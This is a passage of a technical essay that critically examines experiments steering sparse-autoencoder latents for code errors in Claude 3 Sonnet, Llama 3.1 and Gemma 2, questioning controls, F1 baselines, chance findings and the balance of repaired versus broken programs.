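The obvious control is the same prompt, including the extra `>>>`, without the clamp. The default output printed beside the steered one is again the `NameError` traceback. It probably comes from the prompt without the extra marker, since a traceback is an unlikely continuation of a line that begins with `>>>`. If so, the comparison changes two things at once, and the unsteered model might have rewritten the function too. A second control would keep the clamp and the marker but start from a correct `add`. If the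 model retyped that as well, the rewriting would not be a repair. A harder test would use a bug whose correction is not the most predictable text, such as a function that returns `left + right` when a comment specifies `left` plus twice `right`.

This is the only one of the three experiments in which the model writes a program. It steers toward correct code, and the main text does not report the reverse test, in which the code error latent is raised while the model writes a program from a description. Templeton and colleagues ran a similar test with a different latent, 1M/570621, which is active on security vulnerabilities. The unsteered model completed a short C program that copied the text "Hello, World!" into newly allocated memory and then released the memory. With the latent clamped to five times its maximum, the program allocated only 13 bytes, wrote 14 bytes into them (13 characters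 plus the end marker that C stores after text), and never released the memory. These defects are in a program the model wrote, so the result does not depend on how one interprets a prediction. This is again a single example, but it makes it plausible that clamping one latent can make a model's own code worse. It is unknown whether the code error latent would do so.

### Whether an invented traceback is a judgement

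Each of the three prompts was a bare transcript for the model to continue, with no question or request, so the invented traceback is first of all a prediction of the next text. Three different states of the model could explain it. The clamp may only have raised the probability of error text. The model may have predicted that this session would end in an error. Or it may have treated the function as faulty, in a way that would also affect how it responds to the function in other settings.

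The word "believe" suggests the last of these, but a traceback alone is not enough evidence for it. A model that believed the function was broken should also say so when asked in plain English whether it works, recommend another version when offered a choice, and change the code when asked to fix it. Templeton and colleagues asked a question in words when they steered their addition latent, and the model gave a wrong result and a matching explanation. They report no comparable answer for the code error latent.

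The function contains no fault, so the steered model had to invent the one in its traceback. It placed the error in the addition, on the only line of the function that does any work. The clamp set the latent to the same value on every token, so it signaled that something was wrong without indicating where, and this location is roughly what one would expect from such a signal. But the model would probably have placed the error on the same line if steering had only made it start a traceback and it had then completed the text.

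Pushing along the direction made the model write an error report that the code did not warrant, and pushing against it on faulty code prevented a warranted one. These results support the weakest claim, that the direction causally affects the model's output on these prompts. The stronger claims remain open because the output could change without a change in how the model assesses the code.

### One run of each

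Templeton and colleagues show one output for each of the three experiments. They do not say how many sessions they tried or how often the clamp worked, and they report only one positive and one negative strength. It is therefore unclear whether the invented traceback appears for nearly every correct function or only for this one, and whether it appears gradually or suddenly as the clamp strength increases. They also warn that the third result may not hold if the wording changes slightly.

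The main text also reports no control direction for this latent. A clamp of this size greatly disturbs the model's activations, and that alone may well make it more likely to predict an error, since garbled input is often faulty. If clamping an unrelated latent by the same amount also produced tracebacks, the first experiment would provide little evidence that this latent represents errors in particular.

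Clamping the latent in both directions serves as a partial control. The negative clamp turned an accurate `NameError` into the correct sum, in a neatly formed session, and the positive clamp turned a correct sum into an error. It is hard to see why an indiscriminate disturbance would have these opposite effects, and this is the best reason to think that the direction has something specific to do with errors or error messages. The evidence would be stronger if the experiments had tested both signs on both prompts. A positive clamp on the faulty function would be especially informative. If the traceback still contained `rihgt`, the model would have located the bug by some route that the clamp left intact. If the model produced the same false `TypeError`, the clamp would have overridden whatever the model had registered about the actual bug.

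Templeton and colleagues compared a few of their latents with dense directions. They computed each dense direction from the examples they had used to identify the latent, subtracting the average activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones. In most cases, steering along the dense direction did not change the model's behaviour in the expected way, even where steering with the latent had worked. This suggests that the SAE finds useful directions from very few examples. The comparison does not replace a control direction, because the dense direction was meant to work. Templeton and colleagues also do not say in the main-text summary whether code errors were among the cases.

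They were fairly open about these limits. They write that they aimed to establish that latents have the causal effects they expected, rather than to improve steering. They also say they could be misled by latents whose effects differ from what their activations suggest, but report having seen no evidence of this.

### Names taken from the strongest examples

The label "code error" comes from a few hand-written prompts and from texts on which the latent is unusually active. Naming latents this way can mislead, because the strongest examples may be a small and atypical part of the text on which a latent is active, and a name that fits them may be wrong for the rest.

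Templeton and colleagues tested how well labels fit four other latents, chosen because their meanings seemed simple. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label clearly identifies it). The labels fit strong activations very well but weaker ones less well. For example, a latent for transit infrastructure was weakly active on assembly instructions about which holes to use for which parts. The main text does not include such ratings for the code error latent. Most of its activations may well be weak, in which case the label could describe only a minority of the tokens on which it is active.

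Scaling Monosemanticity argues that very weak activations probably mean little, and that the strongest ones influence the model most. It also reports that rounding weak activations down to zero can make latents more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. This reasonably supports using the label as a summary of the latent's largest effects. Weak activations could still matter in total if there are many of them. A latent that marks bugs when strongly active might contribute to an unrelated computation when weakly active, and removing it would then damage the model's work on ordinary text. Weak activations of latents with different names could also carry information about errors.

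The second experiment is weak evidence against the first of these worries. With the latent pushed far below zero at every token, the model still continued the session sensibly. But its continuation was a single digit, which would not reveal much damage. Testing the same clamp on ordinary programming tasks and prose would be more informative.

The code error label comes from the latent's strongest examples, and clamping the latent to three times its maximum tests the label at a value beyond even those. The examples and the clamping results agree, but neither shows what the latent contributes at low values, such as a tenth of its maximum, where the label is most doubtful and where most of the latent's activations may fall.

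The size of the SAE also affects the label. Templeton and colleagues found that latents in a small SAE often split into more specific ones in a larger SAE. One San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE became two in the next size up and eleven in the largest. The code error latent comes from the smallest SAE, and the main text mentions no counterparts in the other two. It may be one unit of the model's own representation, or it may combine several (undefined names, invalid arguments, impossible arithmetic) that a larger SAE would separate. If it combines several, clamping it would raise them all, which might explain why the model invented a type error when nothing in the prompt suggested one.

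### The attempt to repeat the results on Llama 3.1

Claude 3 Sonnet is a closed model, so researchers outside Anthropic cannot rerun these experiments on it. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce the original paper's main findings on an open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They used public SAEs with 32,768 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. Since they could not compare the same latents, they had to assume that different models develop broadly similar ones.

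They did not test a code error latent. Their paper mentions it as an example of what Anthropic found, and none of the latents they steer in the main text concerns errors in code. Their results therefore neither confirm nor contradict the three experiments, but they are relevant to how much one should conclude from such experiments.

Steering worked on a layer 18 latent that was active on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Raising the latent changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee, and lowering it removed coffee from a description of a Swedish breakfast. Steering worked best in the middle layers, which is consistent with Anthropic's choice of a middle layer. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and to have little effect in late ones.

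However, the effects were often fragile. Steering with a tennis latent changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A latent for the health effects of coffee made the favourite drink coffee at a coefficient of 5 but hot tea at 6, and by 8 the syntax had begun to break down. Raising a latent labelled as being about pigeons made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird. These coefficients multiply the latent direction itself, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's multiples of the maximum. Templeton and colleagues published only one positive strength for the code error latent, and these results show that the outcome could depend heavily on the strength chosen.

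The paper's title comes from the case that most resembles the problem with the code error latent. An automatic procedure had labelled a latent in layer 29 "references to coffee". Ronge and colleagues found that it was active on the letters "coff", whether they began "coffee shop" or "coffin". Raising it to a coefficient of 10 nevertheless made the model name coffee as its favourite drink. Someone who ran only that experiment would have taken it as confirmation of the label. But the texts that activate the latent are evidence that it represents the letters, and so is the result of lowering it on a sentence about a funeral. Without steering, the model wrote that five people lowered the coffin into the grave. With the latent lowered, it wrote "casket", a different word with the same meaning.

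Raising the code error latent and getting an error message is the same kind of experiment as raising this latent and getting coffee. The label predicts the result, but so does a simpler explanation based on words. For code, the equivalent of the funeral sentence would be a prompt that lets the model indicate that a program fails without using the words of an error message, as with `lemon` in the `try` block.

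Ronge and colleagues fixed the random seed and generated 70 tokens for each prompt. Like Anthropic, they used hand-picked examples, and they said they lacked the resources for a representative sample. Neither set of examples therefore shows how often steering works or fails. They argue that a few easily found failures are enough to cause concern if anyone means to rely on steering for safety. For the narrower question of what one latent does, the failures mainly show that a latent's label can be wrong even when steering with it produces a striking output on a single prompt.

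## Choosing latents that separate passing from failing programs

People named the code error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet based on texts they had examined. Tahimic and Cheng (October 2025) instead used test results to choose their latents. They had Gemma 2 2B attempt the MBPP problems, ran the tests, and searched the model's SAEs for the latents whose activations differed most between the problems it solved and those it failed. This search is repeatable and measures how closely a latent is associated with failure.

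### The original method for names

The procedure comes from Ferrando and colleagues' study of known and unknown names. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had Gemma 2 complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the rest. At the last token of each name, they recorded which latents were active, then scored each latent by how much more often it was active on one kind of name than the other.

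Ferrando and colleagues also tried to avoid latents that scored well for the wrong reason. They excluded any latent active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of general text, because such a latent probably tracks something common in language. They then ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four types of name, so a latent that separated real players from invented ones but failed on songs would rank low. The top-ranked latents were active almost exclusively on one kind of name. When they tested 283 song titles released after the models' training, the latents for unknown names were active more often, as they had expected.

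They also looked for latents that predict a wrong answer, using the tokens between the user's question and the model's reply. They expected activations to differ in degree between right and wrong answers, so they compared the averages with a t-statistic. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, the best latent had an AUROC of 0.732. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best latent was also active on general text about missing information, such as a sentence saying that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

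### Two scores for programs

Tahimic and Cheng applied both scores to code. They used half the problems to select latents, 10% to set thresholds and steering coefficients, and the remaining 40% for the experiments. They read the residual stream in all 26 layers at the last token of the prompt and computed every latent's activation. They also kept the filter, excluding latents active on more than 2% of a sample of the Pile.

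To find latents that predict failure, they looked for the largest t-statistic:

$$t^{\text{fail}} = \frac{\mu^{\text{fail}}-\mu^{\text{pass}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{(\sigma^{\text{fail}})^2}{N^{\text{fail}}}+\dfrac{(\sigma^{\text{pass}})^2}{N^{\text{pass}}}}}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the latent's activation on failing or passing problems, and $N$ is the number of problems of each kind. Swapping the two means gives the score for predicting success. To find latents for steering, they used the separation score,

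$$s^{\text{pass}} = f^{\text{pass}} - f^{\text{fail}},$$

where $f$ is the share of problems on which the latent is active at all. The score for failing problems has the opposite sign.

The scores can disagree completely. Suppose a latent is active on every prompt, averaging 5 on failing problems and 4 on passing ones, with a standard deviation of 3 in both groups. With 341 failing and 146 passing problems, roughly what half of MBPP would give, its t-statistic is about 3.4 and its separation score is zero. Tahimic and Cheng wanted graded latents for prediction and switch-like latents for steering, reasoning that a latent active on only one kind of problem would allow a cleaner intervention. The search gave them four:

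| Chosen for | Layer | Latent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting success | 16 | 14439 | $t = 5.086$ |
| Predicting failure | 19 | 5441 | $t = 5.680$ |
| Steering towards passing code | 16 | 11225 | $s = 0.221$ |
| Steering towards failing code | 25 | 2853 | $s = 0.201$ |

The steering latents separate passing from failing problems only weakly. A separation score $s$ of 0.221 could mean that a latent is active on 61% of passing problems and 39% of failing ones, or on 22% of passing problems and no failing ones. In either case, predicting success only from whether the latent is active would give an AUROC of $(1+s)/2$, or 0.61, on the problems used for selection. The best latents for names in Ferrando and colleagues' experiments had separation scores well above 0.221.

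The adaptation also omitted a safeguard. Ferrando and colleagues required a latent to work for players, films, cities and songs, whereas Tahimic and Cheng chose the highest-scoring latents over all problems together. They could have divided MBPP into, say, problems about strings, lists and arithmetic, and required a latent to separate passing from failing programs in each. Without that requirement, a latent can score highest because it represents a topic the model happens to handle badly.

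### What the end of the prompt contains

The last token of the prompt comes before any code, and every prompt ends with the same comment, `# Solution:`, so any difference in a latent's activation there comes from the description and the tests. If the model wrote ten programs for one problem at a higher temperature and four passed, the latent would have had the same value before all ten. The latent can therefore at best track how likely the model is to solve a problem, and cannot distinguish correct from incorrect programs for the same problem.

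Such a latent plausibly tracks problem difficulty. One MBPP problem asks for the minimum-cost path through a grid, and another asks for the volume of a sphere. Without seeing any of a small model's code, a programmer could guess which problem it is more likely to fail. Models represent this kind of information clearly. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes to predict how hard people had found problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the human ratings. Across models, half of the best probes for these problems read the last token of the prompt, where Tahimic and Cheng also looked.

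Much of the information needed to predict success is in the problem's text. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, predicted whether models would solve problems from LiveCodeBench, a harder programming benchmark, within five attempts. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a probe on activations before any output reached an AUROC of 0.91, but a classifier given only the problem's word frequencies reached 0.86. For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the word-frequency classifier did slightly better than the probe (0.83 against 0.81). But on mathematics problems, the same study found that activations carry information about which problems are hard for the particular model, beyond how hard people find them. A latent that predicts failure could therefore reflect Gemma's own abilities.

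Prompt length is another possible shortcut. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. A probe at the last prompt token reached an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for length alone. The probe still reached 0.842 after the linear effect of length was removed from every dimension of the activations, so most of its success did not depend on length. Tahimic and Cheng report roughly 0.6 for their latents, but the two results are not directly comparable because the models and problems differ. Still, a latent that performs at that level should at least be compared with length and vocabulary on the same problems, and Tahimic and Cheng do not report such a comparison.

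Tahimic and Cheng interpret the failure predictor as an anomaly detector because its direction makes tokens such as `None`, `NONE` and the Japanese word for "none" more likely. But these tokens show what the latent promotes, which Arad and colleagues found is often a poor guide to what activates a latent in this same model. Determining what the latent detects would require comparing the prompts on which it is strongest with those on which it is weakest. Promoting "none" would also fit a latent for missing answers, similar to the one Ferrando and colleagues found, which could activate without anything anomalous in the prompt.

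The difficulty explanation is also uncertain. At temperature zero, the prompt determines the whole program, including any bug, so the activations at the end of the prompt may already contain part of a faulty plan. For a function called `char_frequency`, Gemma wrote a single line that returned a count of zero for every character. Counting characters is easy, and the model's activations may have reflected that faulty line before it wrote the first token. Reading the latent at the end of the prompt cannot distinguish a faulty plan from a difficult task.

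A latent that tracks problem difficulty may also influence whether a program passes. When Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards the "easy" end of its difficulty direction, it solved more problems on a mathematics benchmark, apparently because it got stuck repeating itself less often. A model may well write differently when it treats a problem as hard, so the latent could affect the outcome without detecting a bug.

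### Detection against a constant answer

Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the failure predictor detects errors reliably. They base this on its F1 score of 0.821, compared with 0.504 for the success predictor. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that the rule flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the correct flags, $FP$ the false alarms and $FN$ the misses. Correctly clearing a case adds nothing to the score. A rule that flags everything can therefore do well if most cases are positive. If a share $q$ of the programs fail, always answering "will fail" has precision $q$, recall 1 and

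$$F_1=\frac{2q}{1+q}.$$

With a pass rate of 29.9%, $q$ is 0.701 and the constant answer gets 0.824, slightly more than the latent.

The actual counts make this clearer. The percentages in the paper fit an evaluation set of 388 problems, of which 116 passed and 272 failed. Their corruption rate of 14.66%, for instance, is 17 out of 116, and their correction rate of 4.04% is 11 out of 272. On that set, the reported precision and recall correspond to these numbers of flags:

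| Rule | Problems flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure predictor | 381 of 388 | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 |
| Always "will fail" | 388 of 388 | 0.701 | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| Success predictor | 265 of 388 | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 |
| Always "will pass" | 388 of 388 | 0.299 | 1.000 | 0.460 |

The failure predictor flagged all but seven programs, of which three passed and four failed. Tahimic and Cheng propose using it to alert developers to likely errors, among other uses, but it would have sent 113 of the 116 working programs for review. They also suggest steering only when the predictor predicts an error. At this threshold, only three working programs would have been left unsteered.

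The success predictor is the more informative of the two at the chosen thresholds, despite its lower F1. Of the 123 problems it left unflagged, 103 (84%) failed, compared with 70% of all problems. A developer who wants to catch failures would do better to review the problems on which this latent is low.

This undermines the paper's claim that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but has no corresponding representation of correct code. The two latents have about the same AUROC, around 0.6, and AUROC does not depend on how many problems fail. The gap between 0.821 and 0.504 arises mostly because failing problems are more than twice as common as passing ones. If Gemma had passed 70% of the problems, two equally weak latents would probably have given the reverse result.

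Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, explain why a weak predictor tuned for F1 flags nearly everything. They prove that a classifier with accurate probabilities gets the highest F1 by flagging every case whose probability of being positive exceeds half the best achievable F1. If the best F1 is near 0.82, it should flag any problem with more than a 41% chance of failing. The average problem here has a 70% chance, and a signal with an AUROC of 0.6 rarely lowers that estimate to 41%. A classifier with no information should flag every case. A threshold tuned for F1 would therefore behave much like the one Tahimic and Cheng used.

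Other thresholds would make the latent only slightly more useful. Suppose its activations on passing and failing problems formed two bell curves of equal width with an AUROC of 0.6. A threshold that flagged half of the failing problems would also flag 36% of the passing ones, and about 76% of the flagged problems would fail, compared with 70% of all problems.

### The chat model and higher temperatures

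Tahimic and Cheng report that the failure predictor remained reliable in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, with an F1 of 0.772. That model solved 149 of the 388 problems (38.4%), so always predicting failure gives an F1 of 0.762, which is 0.01 lower. A rule that correctly identified eight working programs and predicted failure for every other program would also score 0.772. Tahimic and Cheng treat an F1 above 0.75 as reliable, but always predicting failure meets that standard for both models.

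They also varied the temperature from 0 to 1.4 and found that F1 for failing code rose from 0.821 to 0.986. They attribute this to anomalies remaining detectable however random the sampling is. However, the latent's activation at the end of the prompt is the same at every temperature, so with a fixed threshold the flags are also the same, and only the number of failing programs changes.

If 97.2% of programs failed, always answering "will fail" would score an F1 of 0.986, while always answering "will pass" would score about 0.05. A failure rate that high is plausible at a temperature of 1.4, since a single badly chosen token can break a program. Tahimic and Cheng take the decline in the success predictor's F1 as confirmation that it tracks only superficial formatting, but even a good predictor's F1 would tend to fall as passing programs became rare.

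### How high a score chance would produce

Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents, lists a set of about 16,000 for a layer of Gemma 2 2B. If each layer's set was that size, the search over 26 layers covered more than 400,000 candidates, enough for the highest t-statistic to be large by chance even if no latent is related to correctness. If the t-statistics were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the largest would average about 4.7. It would be at least 5.09, the success predictor's score, in 7 or 8 searches out of 100, and at least 5.68, the failure predictor's score, in about 3 out of 1,000.

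These figures are only a rough guide. Many latents are inactive at the last token and cannot be selected, so there are fewer candidates and the top scores are stronger evidence than the figures imply. But the formula also inflates scores, because according to the paper $\mu$ and $\sigma$ cover only the prompts on which a latent is active, while $N$ counts all prompts. For a latent active on one prompt in ten, this makes the score about three times too large.

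The detection results limit how much this can matter for the two predictors. A threshold on the failure predictor's activation flags 381 of 388 problems and clears the rest, so the latent must be active on at least those 381. That is nearly every prompt, so its score needs hardly any correction. By the same reasoning, the success predictor is active on at least 265 problems. If it was active about as often on the problems used for selection, its corrected t-statistic could be as low as 4.2, which a search of this size could easily produce by chance.

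The problems not used to select the latents provide better evidence. With 116 passing and 272 failing problems, the AUROC of an irrelevant latent would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. An AUROC of 0.6 is about three standard deviations above 0.5, and only one latent per outcome was left to test. The correlation is therefore probably real, though weak.

The steering latents have no such support. For a latent active on half of the prompts, chance differences between passing and failing problems would have a standard deviation of about 0.05 in the selection set, which puts the scores of 0.221 and 0.201 at 4.5 and 4.1 standard deviations from zero. If 1,000 latents were active on about half of the prompts, the best would typically reach 0.16 by chance, and with 10,000 it would reach 0.19. Both steering scores are above 0.19, but not far above it. To test whether they exceed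 chance, one could shuffle the pass and fail labels, repeat the whole search several hundred times, and record the best score each time. Tahimic and Cheng report no test of this kind.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, offers a more elaborate remedy, which gives every latent a synthetic double that has the same correlations with the other latents but no link to the label. The method keeps only latents that predict the label better than their doubles by a margin, chosen so that on average at most 10% of the selected latents should be false discoveries. In a test on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, 129 of the 512 most active latents in a small model passed. But the method needs more labelled examples than latents. Enkhbayar had 4,096 sentences, while Tahimic and Cheng had fewer than 500 problems for selection and would first have had to discard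 nearly all of their candidates.

Even a perfect selection test would show only that a latent correlates with failure, not that it causes it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports that ablation supported the assigned meaning of only 45% of latents chosen by an activation score, compared with 0.5% for matched controls. Tahimic and Cheng measured prediction on one pair of latents and steered with the other. They report no steering results for the latent that predicts failure, so their experiments do not show whether raising its activation would make Gemma's programs fail.

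## Steering Gemma 2 to repair and to break programs

Tahimic and Cheng steered with the two latents with the highest separation scores, latent 11225 in layer 16 for passing code and latent 2853 in layer 25 for failing code. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B's programs passed on 116 of the 388 test problems and failed on 272. They then had the model answer the same prompts again while adding a fixed multiple of one latent direction to the residual stream, and reran the tests. The correction rate is the share of the 272 failing problems on which the new program passed, and the corruption rate is the share of the 116 passing problems on which it failed.

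"Correction" is slightly misleading here, because the steered model never receives the failed program. It generates a new one from the same description and tests, and the new program may have nothing in common with the old one.

### The coefficients and the rates

Tahimic and Cheng tuned the coefficients on a tenth of MBPP set aside for that purpose, and chose 29 for the correct-steering latent and 287 for the incorrect-steering one. That tenth contains about 97 problems, of which Gemma would fail about 68. If steering repairs 4% of those, it repairs about three programs, so a difference of one program could have decided between two candidate coefficients. The value 29 is therefore a rough choice, and a somewhat different one might work as well or better.

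With a coefficient of 29, the correct-steering latent repaired 4.04% of the failing programs (11 of 272) and broke 14.66% of the working ones (17 of 116). Both rates are uncertain because the samples are small, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2.3% to 7.1% for repairs and 9.4% to 22.2% for breakages.

One of the failing programs was `char_frequency`, in which a single line gave every character a count of zero. For "program", the function should give 2 for r and 1 for every other letter, so a correct version has to go through the string and count. This fix changes the method, not just the spelling or layout. But steering can at most have made Gemma use an ability it already had.

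Steering the instruction-tuned model with the same latent and coefficient corrected 7 of 239 failing programs (2.93%). Chance could easily explain the difference from the base model's 4.04%. Tahimic and Cheng take the result as evidence that instruction tuning reuses mechanisms from the original training. The result does show that steering still changes some outcomes after tuning, but most directions that disturb the base model would probably disturb the tuned model too. The tuned model starts with 149 working programs, so breaking more than seven of them (4.7%) would outweigh the gain.

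### Why the other latent wrote eights

Steering with the incorrect-steering latent made Gemma output repeated "8" tokens, not the faulty programs it was expected to produce. Such output fails every test, but a programmer would not call it a bug. A plausible bug is an error in otherwise valid Python, such as a `<` where `<=` belongs or a missing case for an empty list.

Neuronpedia's entry for the latent largely explains this. It lists the tokens that the latent direction promotes most when multiplied by the model's output weights. The top token is `8` (2.03), followed by " eight" (1.59) and other forms of the word, including the Chinese character for eight and the Indonesian *delapan*. The direction makes tokens such as "nineteen", "seventeenth" and Arabic words for three less likely. An automatically written description of the texts that activate the latent mentions alphanumeric characters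 and symbols common in code, but not errors.

The layer matters as much as the token list. This SAE reads the output of layer 25, which is the model's last because the numbering starts at 0. After that point the model only normalizes the vector and compares it with the output weights of each token. Apart from a final step that does not alter the ranking, the score of token $t$ is

$$z_t = \mathbf{u}_t \cdot \frac{\mathbf{x}+\alpha\,\mathbf{d}}{\mathrm{RMS}(\mathbf{x}+\alpha\,\mathbf{d})},$$

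where $\mathbf{u}_t$ holds the token's output weights and RMS is the root mean square of the vector's entries. The divisor is the same for all tokens, so only the numerators decide which token comes first. With $\alpha=287$, the push contributes about $287\times2.03\approx583$ to the numerator for `8`, about 456 to the one for " eight", and close to nothing for most other tokens. Unless the unsteered vector $\mathbf{x}$ favours some other token by more than that, the model writes `8`, whatever the problem. If the push is still there at the next token, the model writes `8` again.

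To produce a plausible bug, steering would have to affect the model differently at different points in the program. The model should write valid code at most tokens and make a wrong choice at one, in a way that fits the surrounding code. Later layers could in principle turn a general signal for faulty code into such a choice, but the incorrect-steering latent is in layer 25, the last layer. The correct-steering latent is in layer 16, with nine layers after it, so the failure of the incorrect-steering latent is weak evidence about what the correct-steering latent does.

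The size of the coefficient also fits this explanation. *Look Before You Steer* found that in deep layers, a fixed effect required a greater steering strength than any tested. A search for the coefficient that breaks the most working programs could also select one that produces gibberish, because gibberish breaks all of them. A screenful of eights and a subtly wrong loop count equally toward the corruption rate. Sorting broken programs by whether they fail to parse, crash, or return a wrong answer would have distinguished gibberish from subtle errors.

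It is odd that a latent for the number eight scored highest for failing code. Perhaps it was active on prompts whose tests contained certain numbers, and Gemma happened to do badly on those problems. Or it may have come first by chance, since the search was large enough for that to happen. Perhaps it should not have been a candidate, because Neuronpedia reports that it is active on 2.7% of tokens in a sample of the Pile, above Tahimic and Cheng's 2% limit. Their own sample evidently gave a lower figure.

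Results on other tasks give little reason to expect that subtracting a failure latent instead would repair programs. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, steered the same Gemma model with latents that correlate with right or wrong answers. Subtracting the single latent most associated with wrong answers left accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, practically unchanged (52.23% before and 52.24% after). Subtracting one such latent in each layer lowered it to 49.45%.

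### The balance on a thousand problems

A correction rate and a corruption rate cannot simply be subtracted, because they are shares of different groups. If a model passes a share $p$ of the problems, with correction rate $c$ and corruption rate $b$, steering changes the pass rate by

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,c - p\,b.$$

For every 1,000 problems, Gemma passes 299 and fails 701 without steering. Steering repairs 4.04% of the failing programs ($701\times0.0404\approx28$) and breaks 14.66% of the working ones ($299\times0.1466\approx44$), so 283 pass and the pass rate falls from 29.9% to about 28.3%. On the actual test set, the number of working programs fell from 116 to 110.

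The loss could be due to chance. Steering changed the outcome on 28 problems, 17 for the worse and 11 for the better. If each change were equally likely to be good or bad, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three. The data are compatible with a small gain but are not evidence of one. At these rates of repair and breakage, steering would raise the pass rate only for a model that solved fewer than $c/(b+c)\approx22\%$ of the problems without steering, because such a model has fewer working programs to break.

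Cho and colleagues measure the same kind of balance with a side effect ratio, the share of changed answers that changed for the worse. For Gemma's programs it is 17 out of 28, or 0.61. Their own method chooses latents by their activations on the tokens the model generates, not on the prompt, and sets each coefficient to the latent's average activation on correct answers. Steering with a single latent gave a ratio of 0.25 on MMLU, where the answer is one letter. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in several written steps, the ratio was 0.57 and accuracy fell from 54.4% to 53.6%. With one latent in every layer, average accuracy on GSM8K dropped to 40.3% and varied greatly between runs.

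Cho and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a constant push accumulates over a long answer, and that different steps of a solution may need different pushes. This explanation applies readily to code, because a program is a long answer that one wrong token can break. A fixed vector that helps the model choose a method may cause an error ten tokens later, when the model has to close a bracket.

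### Steering only when failure is predicted

Tahimic and Cheng propose to avoid the damage by steering only when the failure predictor flags a problem, but that latent flags nearly all of them.

Of the 701 problems that would fail, it flags about 690. Only 70.3% of its flags are correct, so it must flag about 982 problems in all, including about 292 of the 299 that would pass. That leaves seven working programs unsteered, and constant steering would have broken one of them. The pass rate is therefore about 28.4%, compared with 28.3% under constant steering.

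This calculation assumes that steering repairs and breaks the same shares of flagged programs as of all programs. With 98% of the problems flagged, the assumption can hardly be far wrong. It becomes more doubtful with a stricter threshold, which would flag fewer problems but with more confidence. Steering pays on a group of problems only if the share $q$ that would fail satisfies $q\,c > (1-q)\,b$, which gives

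$$q > \frac{b}{b+c} \approx 0.78.$$

Under the bell curves assumed earlier, a threshold that flags half of the failing problems has a precision of about 76%, just below the break-even point. It would spare about two thirds of the working programs but give up half of the repairs. Stricter thresholds lead to a gain, but even the best one, which flags only about 15% of the failing problems, adds less than one working program per 1,000.

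The latent that predicts success would make a better alarm, because 84% of the problems it did not flag failed, which is above break-even. The table compares the options per 1,000 problems, again with equal rates in every group.

| When to steer | Repaired | Broken | Programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 299 |
| Always | 28 | 44 | 283 |
| When the failure predictor flags the problem | 28 | 43 | 284 |
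| Same, with a threshold that flags half of the failing problems | 14 | 16 | 297 |
| When the success predictor does not flag the problem | 11 | 8 | 302 |
| When the unsteered program fails its tests | 28 | 0 | 327 |

A gain of three programs per 1,000 is about one program on the test set, far too few to measure. The equal rates probably also overstate the benefit of selective steering. Failing programs that came close to working should be the easiest to repair, but a good alarm responds most strongly to problems far beyond the model's ability. Working programs that set off the alarm may also be easier to break than other working programs.

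The approach in the last row doesn't need a latent to flag incorrect programs. All three tests are in the prompt, so a user can run the first program and steer a second attempt only if it fails. Steering then breaks nothing, because the user keeps every program that works. But the model could also make the second attempt without steering, at a higher temperature, so the latent would be useful only if steered attempts succeeded more often than ordinary ones.

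### One control latent and a baseline that never changes

Tahimic and Cheng report that the correction rate is statistically significant, with $p<0.001$ in both the base and the chat model. They compare it with the rate for the unsteered model, which writes the same program every time at temperature zero and so would repair none of the 272 failing programs. If the true rate is zero, a single repair is enough to reject it. The test therefore shows only that steering changed something. The 17 broken programs would also be significant by this test, and so would a few lucky repairs from a random vector.

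Tahimic and Cheng had only one control latent, from layer 1, to test whether this latent repairs more programs than an irrelevant one would. As noted earlier, the same coefficient may be a much larger or smaller disturbance in layer 1 than in layer 16. A single control also doesn't show how much irrelevant latents vary, and this one may be unusually harmless or unusually disruptive. When they deleted the control direction from the model's weights, 5.5% of the failing programs began to pass, more than the 4.04% that correct steering achieved, which suggests that an irrelevant change can repair programs. Deleting a direction everywhere is a different intervention from adding one, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the first is a reason not to assume that the control rate for repairs is near zero.

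A study of medical messages shows why a random baseline matters. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to make language models catch urgent cases they had missed. One of their models routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. When they suppressed the concepts most associated with a hazard, the model caught 17 of the 85 cases it had missed (20%) but lost 25 of the 47 it had caught (53%). When they suppressed random concepts, it caught 26 of the 85 (31%) and lost 29 of the 47 (62%). Compared only with no intervention, the targeted suppression would have seemed to correct some misses while introducing others. But random suppression corrected even more, so the corrections can't be attributed to the chosen concepts.

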